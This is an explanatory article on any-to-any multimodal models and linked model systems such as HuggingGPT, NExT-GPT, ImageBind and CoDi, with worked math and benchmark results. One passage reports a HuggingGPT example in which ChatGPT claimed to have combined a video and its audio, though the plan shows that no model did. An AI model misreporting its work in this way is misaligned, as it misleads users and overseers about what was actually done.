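# Any-to-any AI models and the linking of separate models into larger systems

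## What any-to-any models and linked systems are

An any-to-any model accepts any mix of several kinds of data (modalities), usually text, images, audio and video, and can produce any of them in reply. The popular name is "anything-to-anything", a phrase associated with products such as Gemini Omni. A linked system is meant to handle the same range of data by connecting two or more separately trained models, or several running copies of one model, so that the output of one becomes input to another.

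Any-to-any models and linked systems can look identical to a user. They differ in what passes between their parts, which may be words or numbers that no person can read, and in how much training the parts needed before they could work together.

### From a photograph to a drawing

Suppose a cyclist photographs a bicycle whose chain has come off, asks aloud how to put it back on, and wants a spoken answer and a drawing. The input and output each consist of an image and audio, with no text.

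A language model, the usual core of such a system, reads and writes sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Pictures and sound have to become sequences of tokens too. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a model that cuts every picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and lines them up row by row. A photograph 224 pixels on a side becomes 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 tokens. For sound, the audio encoder described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces one token for about every 160 milliseconds, so a four-second question becomes about 25 tokens.

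The network computes with numbers, so each token needs an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the model. Gato's lists have 2,048 entries. For a piece of text the network looks the list up in a table that it learned in training; for a square of the photograph a small sub-network calculates it from the pixels. An encoder is the part that turns raw data into tokens or embeddings, and a decoder is the part that turns these back into something a person can see or hear. (Papers also use "decoder" for a whole language model of the common design, which has nothing to do with pictures or sound.)

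A builder can combine an existing image encoder and an existing language model instead of training the whole system at once. The builder puts a connector between them, a small trained layer that converts the encoder's embeddings into a form the language model can use. The two large models often stay frozen, which means that their weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not change while the connector is trained.

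The language model now has 221 embeddings to read. It computes further lists of numbers from them, layer after layer, and these are its hidden states. From the last of them it derives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The probability of a whole sequence s₁, …, s_L is therefore a product, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones:

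p(s₁, …, s_L) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})

If some of the new tokens stand for slices of sound, a decoder can build a waveform from them, and the cyclist hears an answer.

Systems often make pictures by diffusion instead, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. *vLLM-Omni* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for running any-to-any models, gives GLM-Image as an example. In GLM-Image, a language model with 9 billion weights determines what the picture should contain and produces tokens for it, and a diffusion network with 7 billion weights generates the picture from those tokens.

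The line between one model and several linked models is not always clear. Yin and colleagues describe any-to-any models as unified architectures trained end to end, yet their own software runs Qwen2.5-Omni, one of their main examples, as three stages on separate engines. The first network writes the text of the answer, the second uses that text and the hidden states behind it to produce sound tokens, and the third makes the waveform. By their definition, Qwen2.5-Omni is one model because its networks are trained jointly. The same chain built from three separately trained networks would be a linked system, specifically a pipeline, because its models run in a fixed order. Some builders apply a stricter test. *AR-Omni* (2026) criticizes several earlier any-to-any models for relying on an outside diffusion decoder to generate images, and presents a single network that produces text, speech and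 image tokens from one vocabulary.

Other linked systems do not fix in advance the order in which the models run. An orchestrator, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, divides the task and assigns the parts to other models. Some of these may be agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results.

In this literature, a unified model is a single model that both interprets and generates a non-text modality, usually images. Early fusion means mixing modalities from the start of training, and late fusion means adding other modalities to an already trained language model. Some papers instead use these terms for where in the architecture the modalities are combined.

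### What goes in and what comes out

Definitions of "any-to-any" tend to describe more capabilities than the models have. Hugging Face's *Multimodal Generation*, a guide to running such models, defines them as language models that process diverse types of input and generate output "in any of these modalities", but its own worked examples return text or audio. Yin and colleagues define the term more carefully. In a footnote, they apply it to any model with multiple input and output modalities and explain that not all such models support every modality as both input and output.

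"Omni" is used even more loosely. *Speech-Omni-Lite* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, mentions OmniVL, which handles images and video but has no native speech, and LLaMA-Omni, which handles speech but not visual input. It also describes Qwen3-Omni as both accepting and producing text, speech, images and video. This appears to be a mistake, because Yin and colleagues, whose software has to run the Qwen-Omni models, list text and audio as their only outputs.

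That pattern, four modalities in and two out, is common. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a later account of the same software, lists the inputs and outputs of every supported model. It classes eight of them as autoregressive omni models. Three of these, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5, take text, audio, images and video and return text and audio. Another three take and return only text and audio. The remaining two, Ming-flash-omni 2.0 and Dynin-Omni, can also return images, but the table lists no video input or output for them. *MGM-Omni* (2025), which is not in the table, has the same inputs and outputs as the Qwen models. MiniMax H3, which is in the table, takes all four modalities and returns video and audio but not text. No model in the table both takes and returns all four.

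So Qwen3-Omni would give the cyclist a spoken answer but no drawing. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, is a better candidate because it supports text, audio and vision as both inputs and outputs.

Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, measured the gap for general-purpose models. They wrote 893 requests, each of which calls for a particular set of output modalities, usually without naming it. One asks what animal is in a clip and how to pronounce its name slowly, so the right answer is audio. The score ignores whether the answer is correct and compares only the set of modalities that came back with the set that the request called for. It is an F1 score,

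F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of returned modalities that the request wanted and R (recall) is the share of wanted modalities that came back. Unrequested text costs nothing, and a link to an existing image or video counts as returning one.

Even on these generous terms, the five models scored between 15.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 34.9 (GPT-5.4) out of 100. Precision was above 99 for all of them, so the low scores come from missing outputs. On this test, being able to generate a second type of output helped more than accepting several more types of input. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five that could natively generate images as well as text. It takes no audio or video, and it failed to process the input of 30.1% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro takes text, images, audio, video and documents and failed on only 8.0%, yet it scored 25.4, well below GPT-5.4.

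Patel and colleagues also tested what amounts to a linked system, giving three language models, including GPT-5.4, tools that sent a written prompt to separate image, audio and video generators. These systems produced 71% of the requested modalities, against about a quarter in the main test. Patel and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they come from partly different models and different settings, and the second run was meant to check the grading. Still, the gap is hard to attribute to the choice of models, since none of those in the main test could generate audio or video.

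### Counting translators and combinations

One reason to want a common representation is that it can reduce the number of converters needed. Translating directly between k modalities requires a separate translator for each direction, such as image to speech and speech to image. Each modality needs a translator into each of the k − 1 others, which makes k(k − 1) in all. If the common representation serves as a hub, each modality needs only one converter into it and one out of it, which makes 2k in all. For four modalities, direct translation takes 12 translators and a hub takes 8 converters. For ten, the numbers are 90 and 20.

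The two counts are equal at k = 3, where both are 6, so with three modalities the count alone gives no reason to prefer a hub, though there may be other reasons. *TMT* (2024), a study of translation between speech, images and text, compared six one-way models with a single model for all six directions, trained on the same data and for the same number of steps. The single model did better in every direction except text to image, where the difference was marginal. In an older example from machine translation, *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) replaced separate translators with one shared model. That model could translate between pairs of languages it had never seen together in training, an ability that a collection of separate translators lacks.

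If text itself serves as the hub, it needs no converter of its own, so the number of converters falls to 2(k − 1), which is 6 for four modalities and 18 for ten. However, any information the text leaves out is lost. For example, a sentence about the cyclist's photograph may mention the loose chain but not which sprocket it fell from.

Counting pairs also understates what an any-to-any model must handle, because inputs and outputs can each mix modalities. Four modalities form 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets. Any set can be the input and any can be the output, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. A model that is any-to-any in the strict sense handles all of them. The table below applies the same count to models already mentioned, leaving documents aside. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that a model handles every mix of the modalities it supports.

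| Model | Takes | Returns | Combinations, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | text, images | text, images | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | text, images, audio, video | text | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Qwen3-Omni | text, images, audio, video | text, audio | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| Dynin-Omni | text, images, audio | text, images, audio | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Strict any-to-any | text, images, audio, video | text, images, audio, video | 15 × 15 = 225 |

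Qwen3-Omni covers a fifth of the total. Dynin-Omni gives up video, gains images as an output, and comes out slightly ahead.

### Precursors

In *Multimodal Deep Learning*, Ngiam, Khosla and colleagues (2011) worked with only two modalities, the sound of speech and video of the speaker's lips, but noted that a separate network for every pattern of present and missing inputs would still mean an exponential number of networks. They instead trained one network to rebuild both sound and video, and blanked out one of the two in two-thirds of the examples. This joined sound and sight in one representation, but the practical output was a label for the letter or digit spoken, and the network did not handle text. It was also less accurate at lip-reading letters than a version that took only video (59.2% against 64.4%). At Google, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*,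 put small converters for text, images, audio and categories around a shared body and trained it on eight tasks at once, including captioning, speech recognition and translation. The model took in three modalities but returned only text and category labels, and its results were below those of the best specialists of the time (86% against 95% on a standard image-recognition test). DeepMind's Gato could also produce actions. Reed and colleagues put text, images, button presses and the torques of a robot's joints into one sequence for a network of 1.2 billion weights, which reached more than half of expert performance on over 450 of 604 control tasks. But they left image tokens out of the training objective, so Gato could caption the cyclist's photograph but could not have drawn the reply.

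### Five ways of joining

Present systems join models, or modalities within one model, in five main ways:

- Through text, where one model writes a request or a description in ordinary words and the next model reads it.
- Through trained connectors, which convert one model's embeddings into a form that another model can use.
- In one shared sequence, where a single network reads and writes the tokens of every modality in one line.
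- Through hidden states or output probabilities, where one model hands over the numbers it has computed before it settles on a word.
- Through message protocols, where agents send each other tasks and results in a format that their builders have agreed on.

Text is the easiest of these to set up, since any two models that handle the same language can use it without further training. People can also read what the models exchange. The tool experiment by Patel and colleagues also points to a weakness of text. They looked at a small sample of outputs that an automatic judge had accepted and people had rejected. Most were responses to requests to edit or adapt a picture or video, and they did not follow the original. Each tool accepted only a written prompt, so the generator never received the material it was supposed to change, which may explain these failures.

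## HuggingGPT: a language model that calls other models

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) describes several systems, built at Google, in which existing models of different modalities exchange plain text. One of these systems captions images. It uses CLIP, a vision model that scores how well a text matches a picture but cannot generate text. CLIP first scores fixed lists of places, objects, image types and numbers of people against the picture, and the system puts the best matches into a template ("I think this photo was taken at a ..."). The language model GPT-3 then generates 20 candidate captions from the completed template. CLIP scores these against the picture, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

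On 100 test images, this method scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions that people wrote. The best earlier method with no training on captions scored 18.0, but ClipCap, which was trained on captions from the same collection, scored 152.4. Part of that gap may come from differences in caption style, since adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the method's score from 44.5 to 76.3.

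The same approach turns questions about video into questions about text. One system captioned key moments of a first-person video and compiled the captions into a timestamped log. When asked "why did I go to the front porch today?", GPT-3 could then answer from the log alone that it was to receive a package. In all these systems, though, Zeng and colleagues wrote the templates and fixed the order of the exchanges.

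### One request through four stages

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, ChatGPT, to coordinate specialist models and set the order in which they run. The specialist models come from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models with descriptions. The system covers 24 types of task in text, images, audio and video. In one published example, a user supplies a picture of an invoice number and writes "read the image example.jpg for me".

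The first stage is planning. ChatGPT receives the request along with the list of task types, some worked examples and the earlier conversation, and returns a list of tasks in a fixed format. Each entry gives the type of task, a number, the tasks it depends on and its inputs. Here the plan has two entries. Task 0 extracts text from the image. Task 1 turns text into speech, and its input is a placeholder for whatever task 0 produces. (ChatGPT evidently took "read" to mean "read aloud".)

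Next, ChatGPT chooses a model for each task. Hugging Face has too many models to describe in one prompt, so a program keeps those of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and gives ChatGPT only the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason. For task 0 it chose a Microsoft model for recognizing printed text, and for task 1 a speech model from Facebook.

The program then runs the models. The text recognizer returned "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305", the program replaced the placeholder with this text, and the speech model produced an audio file. Tasks that do not depend on each other can run at the same time.

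Finally, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply. In this case, the reply included the invoice number, the names of both models and the location of the audio.

ChatGPT handles only text, but HuggingGPT can pass files such as images from one specialist model to another. For example, one model extracts a person's pose from a photograph and a second draws a new picture in that pose. The prompt-only tools that Patel and colleagues tested could not have done this.

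### How well it planned in 2023

Shen and colleagues treated planning as the critical stage and tested it separately. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans. Of these plans, 1,450 had a single task, 1,917 had tasks in sequence and 130 had branching dependencies. The scoring compared only the types of task, not their inputs. GPT-3.5 named the right task for 52.6% of the single-task requests and had an F1 score of 51.9 on the sequences.

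These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than correctness. In a separate test of how varied the examples in the prompt should be, GPT-4 scored at most 67.5% on single-task requests. Only the GPT-4-labeled collection contains such requests, so GPT-4 apparently failed to reproduce its own labels about a third of the time.

Experts also wrote reference plans for 46 complex requests. Accuracy on these was lower:

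| Orchestrator | Tasks in sequence | Branching tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7b | 0% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 | 41.4% | 58.3% |

With so few requests, a single one moves a score by more than four points, but the ranking is clear.

In the most informative test, three experts judged the whole system on another 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as orchestrator, they found 78.5% of the plans and 84.3% of the model choices sensible, and the final result satisfied the request 63.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for Vicuna-13b. The plans probably look much better here than in the table because the table compares each plan with a single reference plan, which penalizes other plans that could serve the same request. However, Shen and colleagues based these requests on task types from Hugging Face's list, so real users' requests might have been harder.

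### From prompting to training

HuggingGPT's orchestrator got all its instructions from the prompt. Researchers have since trained models for this work. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. The reward is higher when the system solves the task, lower when it spends more money or time, and also depends on which tools the user prefers. *E³-Orch* (2026) likewise trains only the orchestrator and leaves the models it calls unchanged. *AOrchestra* (2026) trains an orchestrator to imitate expert runs. It can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the orchestrator's instructions after each round of attempts, partly to improve how it chooses between models with different costs.

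HuggingGPT writes its whole plan before any specialist model runs, rather than choosing one action, reading the result and then choosing the next. Shen and colleagues argued that working step by step takes many more calls to the language model, and that one wrong step can send it into an endless loop.

In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared planning in advance with working step by step on 650 business procedures, using 64 tools such as Slack and Google Sheets. The score combined how closely a run followed a reference run with whether it made the right changes and no others. Working step by step was more accurate for every model, by 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which HuggingGPT had used, but by only 8.5 points for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. It also took 23 times as many calls on average across the three models for which they compared the number of calls. Training on 3,000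 complete workflows improved advance planning by an average of 12.2 points across five models.

The step-by-step models could read results along the way, but they also received the actual inputs, which the advance planners did not, and that may explain some of the gap. Most of the team works at Workato, which sells workflow software. Even so, the comparison suggests that planning everything in advance was a much greater handicap in 2023 than it is for the best models now.

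### Errors compound

Linking models by text has two costs, and the first applies to any long chain of steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the result is right only when all of them succeed, the probability of a right result is pⁿ. Five steps at 95% give

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

and ten give 0.60. To get the five-step chain back to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

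Real steps are rarely independent. If the same requests fail at every step, the five-step chain could succeed as often as 95% of the time. If the failures never coincide, it succeeds only 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of the time. Independent failures, which give about 77%, are therefore close to the worst case. HuggingGPT produced sensible plans 78.5% of the time and sensible model choices 84.3% of the time. If these were independent, the success rate would be 66%, fairly close to the measured 63.1%.

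An early error can also cause errors in later models, which cannot detect that the text they receive is wrong. *Optimas* (2025), a paper on improving such systems, describes them as highly sensitive to these cascading failures. Some systems can catch errors, however. If a perfect check allowed one independent retry of each failed step, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the chain of five almost 99% of the time. Using models with overlapping abilities can help too. When asked about an animal in a picture, HuggingGPT ran three models. The captioning model described a zebra lying on a rock, but a classifier gave "tiger" a score of 88.6%, and ChatGPT correctly answered that the animal was a tiger.

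### What a caption leaves out

The second drawback is lost detail. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) calls a caption a "lossy textual channel" because many different images fit the same words.

Let X be the image, C the caption and Y whatever the next model produces from the caption. The mutual information I(X; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. If Y depends on X only through C, then

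I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; C).

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The proof is short. The information that C and Y together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; C) + I(X; Y | C) = I(X; Y) + I(X; C | Y).

The second term on the left is zero, because Y adds no information about X once C is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) is at most I(X; C).

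The same limit applies to any single detail of the image. Suppose the cyclist's chain could have fallen from any of eight sprockets, all equally likely, and the photograph shows which one. This detail contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. The caption "a bicycle with its chain off" fits all eight cases equally well, so it carries none of those bits. However capable the next model is, it can only guess the sprocket, with a one in eight chance of being right. If chains fell from some sprockets more often than others, a model that had learned this could guess better, but it would be using its training rather than the photograph.

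In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in practice. They had models generate multiple-choice questions about 657 images, then discarded some, including those that a model could answer without seeing the image. A text-only model answered the remaining 33,027 from captions. Scores were lower than with the images themselves, by 9.2–16.4% for strong proprietary models and by 11–32.4% for open ones. They estimate that an application that is right 90% of the time with images would be right roughly 74% to 81% of the time with the best captions. The test is demanding because it has about 50 questions per image, none of which the captioner knows in advance.

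*Read Before You Use* (2026) found a larger loss with two small captioning models. It replaced the images in 245 stored items with captions. Every item had originally contained enough information to answer a question, but only 60.8% still held the full answer with one captioner and 67.3% with the other. In one example, the question was about crossed-out dates on a whiteboard calendar, and the captions described the calendar but didn't mention that any dates were crossed out.

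A linked system can get around the limit if one model still has the image and another can send it questions. HuggingGPT's planner can send a specific question to a model that answers questions about pictures. But it has to choose its questions before it receives any results, and any detail they don't cover is still lost.

### The case for compound systems

Despite these drawbacks, many builders prefer to link models. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term "compound AI system" to "The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" (Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), a post from Berkeley's AI research group. According to the paper, Zaharia and colleagues argued that better performance increasingly comes from such systems rather than from language models alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the post's definition of a compound AI system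 as one that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. This definition covers HuggingGPT, but also a single language model with a search engine.

A more recent version of the argument is mainly about cost. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, note that a single model uses as much computation on easy requests as on hard ones. On a set of 100 school math problems, a small Llama model solved 78%, while models that could solve the rest cost up to a hundred times as much per question. A compound system can try the small model first and call the large one only when a check rejects the answer. In their three case studies, on object detection, question answering and math, compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 points of the single models' accuracy while cutting delay by up to 60% and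 cost by up to 71%. These results are good evidence that linking models can save money, but not that it makes a system more capable.

HuggingGPT's builders can also add or replace a specialist model by supplying a new description, without retraining anything else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since given such tool descriptions a common format. The weakness is that developers usually write the descriptions themselves, and download counts are only a rough guide to quality.

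People can also read the text that passes between the parts, which Zeng and colleagues call "an interpretable window" into a system's behavior. In one of HuggingGPT's published examples, a user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. ChatGPT replied that the system had combined the video and the audio, but the plan contains only two tasks, one to make each file, and the results list two separate files. The plan shows that no model combined them, but the text does not show why ChatGPT claimed the system had.

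The drawback of linking models without joint training is that the whole system can be hard to train. Networks usually learn by tracing an error in the output back through every layer and adjusting each weight slightly. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* explains that this does not work across components that are not differentiable. When one model passes a word to another, a tiny change in the first model's weights usually leaves the word unchanged, so there is no gradual effect to trace. *Optimas* works around this by learning a separate reward for each component, designed so that improving one part also improves the whole. NExT-GPT and CoDi avoid the problem by linking existing models with trained connectors, which pass numbers instead of words.

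## NExT-GPT and CoDi: trained connectors between existing models

The embeddings of separately trained models differ in length and meaning. One of CLIP's image encoders, for example, returns 257 lists of 1,024 numbers for each picture. Suppose the language model's own embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The simplest connector is then a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, which turns each list z from the encoder into

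h = Wz.

The connector's output has the right length, so the builder can place it in the language model's input next to the embeddings of the user's words. It does not have to match any real word's embedding, so the connector is not limited to what the vocabulary can express.

W has about 4.2 million weights. To train them, the builder runs captioned pictures through the system and adjusts W so that the language model gives the right caption a higher probability. Both large models can stay frozen, because every step from W to the caption's probability is smooth arithmetic, and training can trace an error back through the language model to W without changing the language model.

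### Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA

The best-known early connector, from DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), was much larger than a matrix. *Flamingo* joins a frozen vision model to frozen language models of up to 70 billion weights. A small network condenses each image or video into 64 vectors, and new layers inserted between the language model's own let each position in the text draw on those vectors. Flamingo multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers have no effect at first, so training starts from an intact language model. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the largest Flamingo beat the best specially trained models on 6 of 16 image and video tasks.

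The largest Flamingo still had 10.2 billion weights to train. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Salesforce, used a connector with 188 million, called a Q-Former. It uses 32 learned queries to extract information from the image encoder's output, and it produces 32 lists of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers as the encoder produced. Li and colleagues first trained the Q-Former on captioned images without the language model, so that the queries would learn to extract the kind of information captions tend to contain. They then trained it with the language model attached and frozen.

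With no example pictures in the prompt, BLIP-2 answered 65.0% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard test about images, compared with 56.3% for Flamingo. But Flamingo reached 67.6% with 32 examples, and it did better on questions that need outside knowledge (50.6% against 45.9%). Li and colleagues suspect that Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge, in which case a better connector would not have helped.

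The connector can be a single matrix, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed with LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. Text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples from the images' captions and the coordinates of objects in them. LLaVA reached 85.1% of GPT-4's score on a synthetic test. But according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), it did poorly on tests that call for one-word answers and tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, because its training data lacked such cases. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, added suitable data and replaced the matrix with a small multi-layer network, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes.

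### ImageBind and the contrastive loss

Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA accept pictures but return only text. Extending their method to sound or depth requires captions for each, and captioned sound is much scarcer than captioned pictures. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) instead pairs each other modality with images. Video usually comes with sound, and a depth camera can record an ordinary picture along with the distances. The team at Meta used such pairs to train encoders that place six modalities in one space: images (including video), text, audio, depth, thermal images and readings from motion sensors. Six modalities form 15 pairs, but ImageBind needs data only for the five that include images. The image and text encoders came from an open version of CLIP and stayed frozen, while the team trained the other four to match them.

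The training uses a contrastive loss. Take a batch of images, each with its own sound. Let qᵢ be the embedding of image i and kᵢ the embedding of its sound, both scaled to length 1. The product qᵢ·kᵢ is then the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(qᵢ·kᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the sounds in the batch, including the right one. The fraction works as the probability of picking the right sound for the image. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply this probability responds to differences in similarity. Girdhar and colleagues add the same loss in the other direction, from each sound to the images.

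Here is a toy batch of two pairs, a bicycle with its bell and a dog with its bark, with these similarities:

| | Bell | Bark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of a bicycle | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Picture of a dog | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With τ = 0.2, the two terms for the picture of the bicycle are exp(0.8/0.2) = 54.6 and exp(0) = 1, so the probability of the bell is 54.6/55.6 = 0.982 and the loss is −ln 0.982 = 0.018. For the picture of the dog, the probability of the bark is 148.4/(148.4 + 20.1) = 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. The average loss over the two pictures is 0.073.

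In the other direction, the bell has a similarity of 0.8 to its own picture and 0.6 to the dog. The probability of the right picture is 54.6/(54.6 + 20.1) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The bark's loss is 0.007, so the average over the sounds is 0.160. The total for the batch is 0.073 + 0.160 = 0.233. If all four similarities were equal, the total would be 2 ln 2 = 1.386. Most of the remaining loss comes from the bell, so the next training step will mainly move the bell's embedding away from the picture of the dog and toward that of the bicycle.

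ImageBind can also match sounds to text, although Girdhar and colleagues never trained it on pairs of the two. A sound and a caption that are both close to the same picture cannot be very far from each other, but this limit is loose. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the picture, each is about 37 degrees from it, so the two could be 74 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.28.

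In practice the match was much better than this worst case. On a test with 50 categories of everyday sounds, ImageBind picked the right category name 66.9% of the time. AudioCLIP, whose training did include sounds with text labels, scored 68.6%. ImageBind's indirect training was therefore nearly as effective as AudioCLIP's direct training, but both models were far below the best specialist model, which scored 97.0%.

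ImageBind only produces embeddings, but Girdhar and colleagues generated images from sounds by feeding its audio embeddings into an existing image generator designed for CLIP embeddings.

### NExT-GPT part by part

In *NExT-GPT*, Wu, Fei and colleagues (2024) placed a language model between ImageBind and three generators, one each for images, audio and video. The National University of Singapore team first posted the paper in September 2023. They presented their system as an answer to HuggingGPT and similar systems, which they said compounded errors and lacked joint training.

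| Part | Model | Weights | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | ImageBind | 1.2 billion | none |
| Input connector | Grouping layers | 28 million | 28 million |
| Language model | Vicuna | 7 billion | 33 million, added to it |
| Output connectors | Three small transformers | 94 million | 94 million |
| Generators | Stable Diffusion, AudioLDM, Zeroscope | 4.1 billion | none |

Only 155 million of NExT-GPT's about 12.4 billion weights are trained, or 1.2%. Of these, 33 million are in small matrices added alongside the language model's frozen weights, a method called LoRA.

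Suppose the cyclist sends NExT-GPT the photograph and asks for a drawing of the repair. ImageBind encodes the photograph square by square. A single square rarely corresponds to a word, so the input connector groups the squares into fewer "concept tokens" before passing them on. Wu and colleagues trained this connector by having the frozen Vicuna caption images, videos and sounds. They also tried simpler designs, and on VQAv2 the grouping design scored 66.7, compared with 65.1 for a Q-Former with a linear layer and 63.8 for a linear layer alone. The order was the same on four other tests, but the gaps are small for such different designs.

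Vicuna then writes its reply. Besides ordinary words, its vocabulary has special signal tokens, roughly 4 for an image, 8 for a sound and 24 for a video. If the reply should include a picture, Vicuna produces the image tokens, and the image generator runs only when they appear. These tokens are the same for every picture, so they can only indicate which generator to use. The description of the picture is in their hidden states, which depend on the whole conversation. An output connector converts these hidden states into the form that Stable Diffusion normally gets from its own text encoder, and Stable Diffusion generates the picture.

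The training loss for the output side has three parts. The first is the next-token prediction loss, which trains Vicuna when to produce signal tokens. The second is the distance between the converted hidden states and the embedding that the generator's text encoder produces for a caption of the desired output. The third is the generator's denoising loss, whose gradients pass back through the frozen generator to the connector.

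Up to this point the system had been trained only to caption pictures, sounds and videos and to generate them from captions. Wu and colleagues therefore built a set of 5,000 conversations in which the modality changes from turn to turn. GPT-4 wrote the dialogue, and the team found or generated the media to go with it. They used this set, along with existing datasets, to train the connectors and the added weights in Vicuna.

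Many of NExT-GPT's results depended heavily on the existing models it connects. On FID, a common measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images, lower scores are better. NExT-GPT scored 10.07 and 11.18 in two settings, while Stable Diffusion, which generates NExT-GPT's images, scored 11.21 on its own. On VQAv2, a test of answering questions about images, NExT-GPT scored 66.7, higher than most of the models compared, though Video-LLaVA, which accepts images and video but returns only text, scored 74.7.

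In the most informative test of the link itself, GPT-4 wrote 100 complex requests for images that needed some reasoning, and five volunteers judged the results. NExT-GPT did better than both HuggingGPT and a version of NExT-GPT in which Vicuna wrote a caption for the image generator. The comparison with the caption version is better evidence of the value of passing hidden states instead of words, because HuggingGPT differs from NExT-GPT in almost every part. However, the system's own builders ran the test, which was small and covered only images.

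### CoDi: generators that work at the same time

In NExT-GPT, each generator runs independently once it has its instructions, so a video's sound and picture can be out of sync. If the cyclist wants a clip of the chain clicking back into place, the picture and the click can each be plausible, but the click can come too early or too late.

*Any-to-Any Generation via Composable Diffusion* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoDi four months before NExT-GPT. CoDi consists of four diffusion models, for text, images, video and audio, with no language model directing them. Tang and colleagues first trained the four models separately and then linked them at two points.

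At the input, CoDi needs to accept any mix of prompts. Tang and colleagues used contrastive training as in ImageBind, but with text as the common partner. They took CLIP's text and image encoders, froze them, and trained encoders for audio and video to match the text. Since all four kinds of prompt then lie in one space, CoDi can combine them in a weighted average,

C = Σ αₘCₘ, with Σ αₘ = 1,

where Cₘ is the embedding of the prompt in modality m and αₘ its weight. The generators had only seen one prompt at a time in training, but an average of several is still a point in a space they can handle. The benefit was modest. Images from a text prompt had an FID of 14.2, and adding an audio prompt made it slightly worse, at 14.9. For video, adding both audio and an image to the text raised the match with the description from 0.2890 to 0.2923.

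The link between the outputs is the more original part. Let zᴬ and zᴮ be the sound and the video at the same step of diffusion, when both are still partly noise. A small network V converts zᴮ into a shared space, and new attention layers in the audio generator read the result while they clean up zᴬ. The video generator does the same with the unfinished sound, so each can adjust to the other before either is complete. The audio generator's loss is the usual one for diffusion, with the other modality as an extra input:

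L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zᴬ, V(zᴮ), t, C)‖².

Here ε is the noise in the sound, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, t is the step and C is the prompt. This stage trains only V and the new attention layers, and the original generators stay frozen.

Four modalities allow 11 combinations of two or more outputs. Tang and colleagues trained only three: text with images, text with audio, and audio with video. These form a chain from images through text and audio to video. A contrastive loss keeps the networks V of the different modalities aligned, so a generator can take input from another generator it wasn't trained with. CoDi could therefore produce images and video together, or three outputs at once. A chain through ten modalities needs 9 trained pairs instead of 45, a saving similar to that from a hub for translation.

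Tang and colleagues then tested whether a pair of CoDi's outputs, such as a video and its audio, matched better when generated jointly than when generated separately from the same prompt. They measured the match as the cosine similarity between the two outputs' embeddings. Joint generation scored higher in every comparison, by 0.005 to 0.017. For video and audio generated from text, the scores were 0.255 and 0.240. These gains are small, and the embeddings came from CoDi's own prompt encoders. The measure mainly shows whether a video and a sound have the same subject, and is probably a poor test of whether the sound comes at the right moment.

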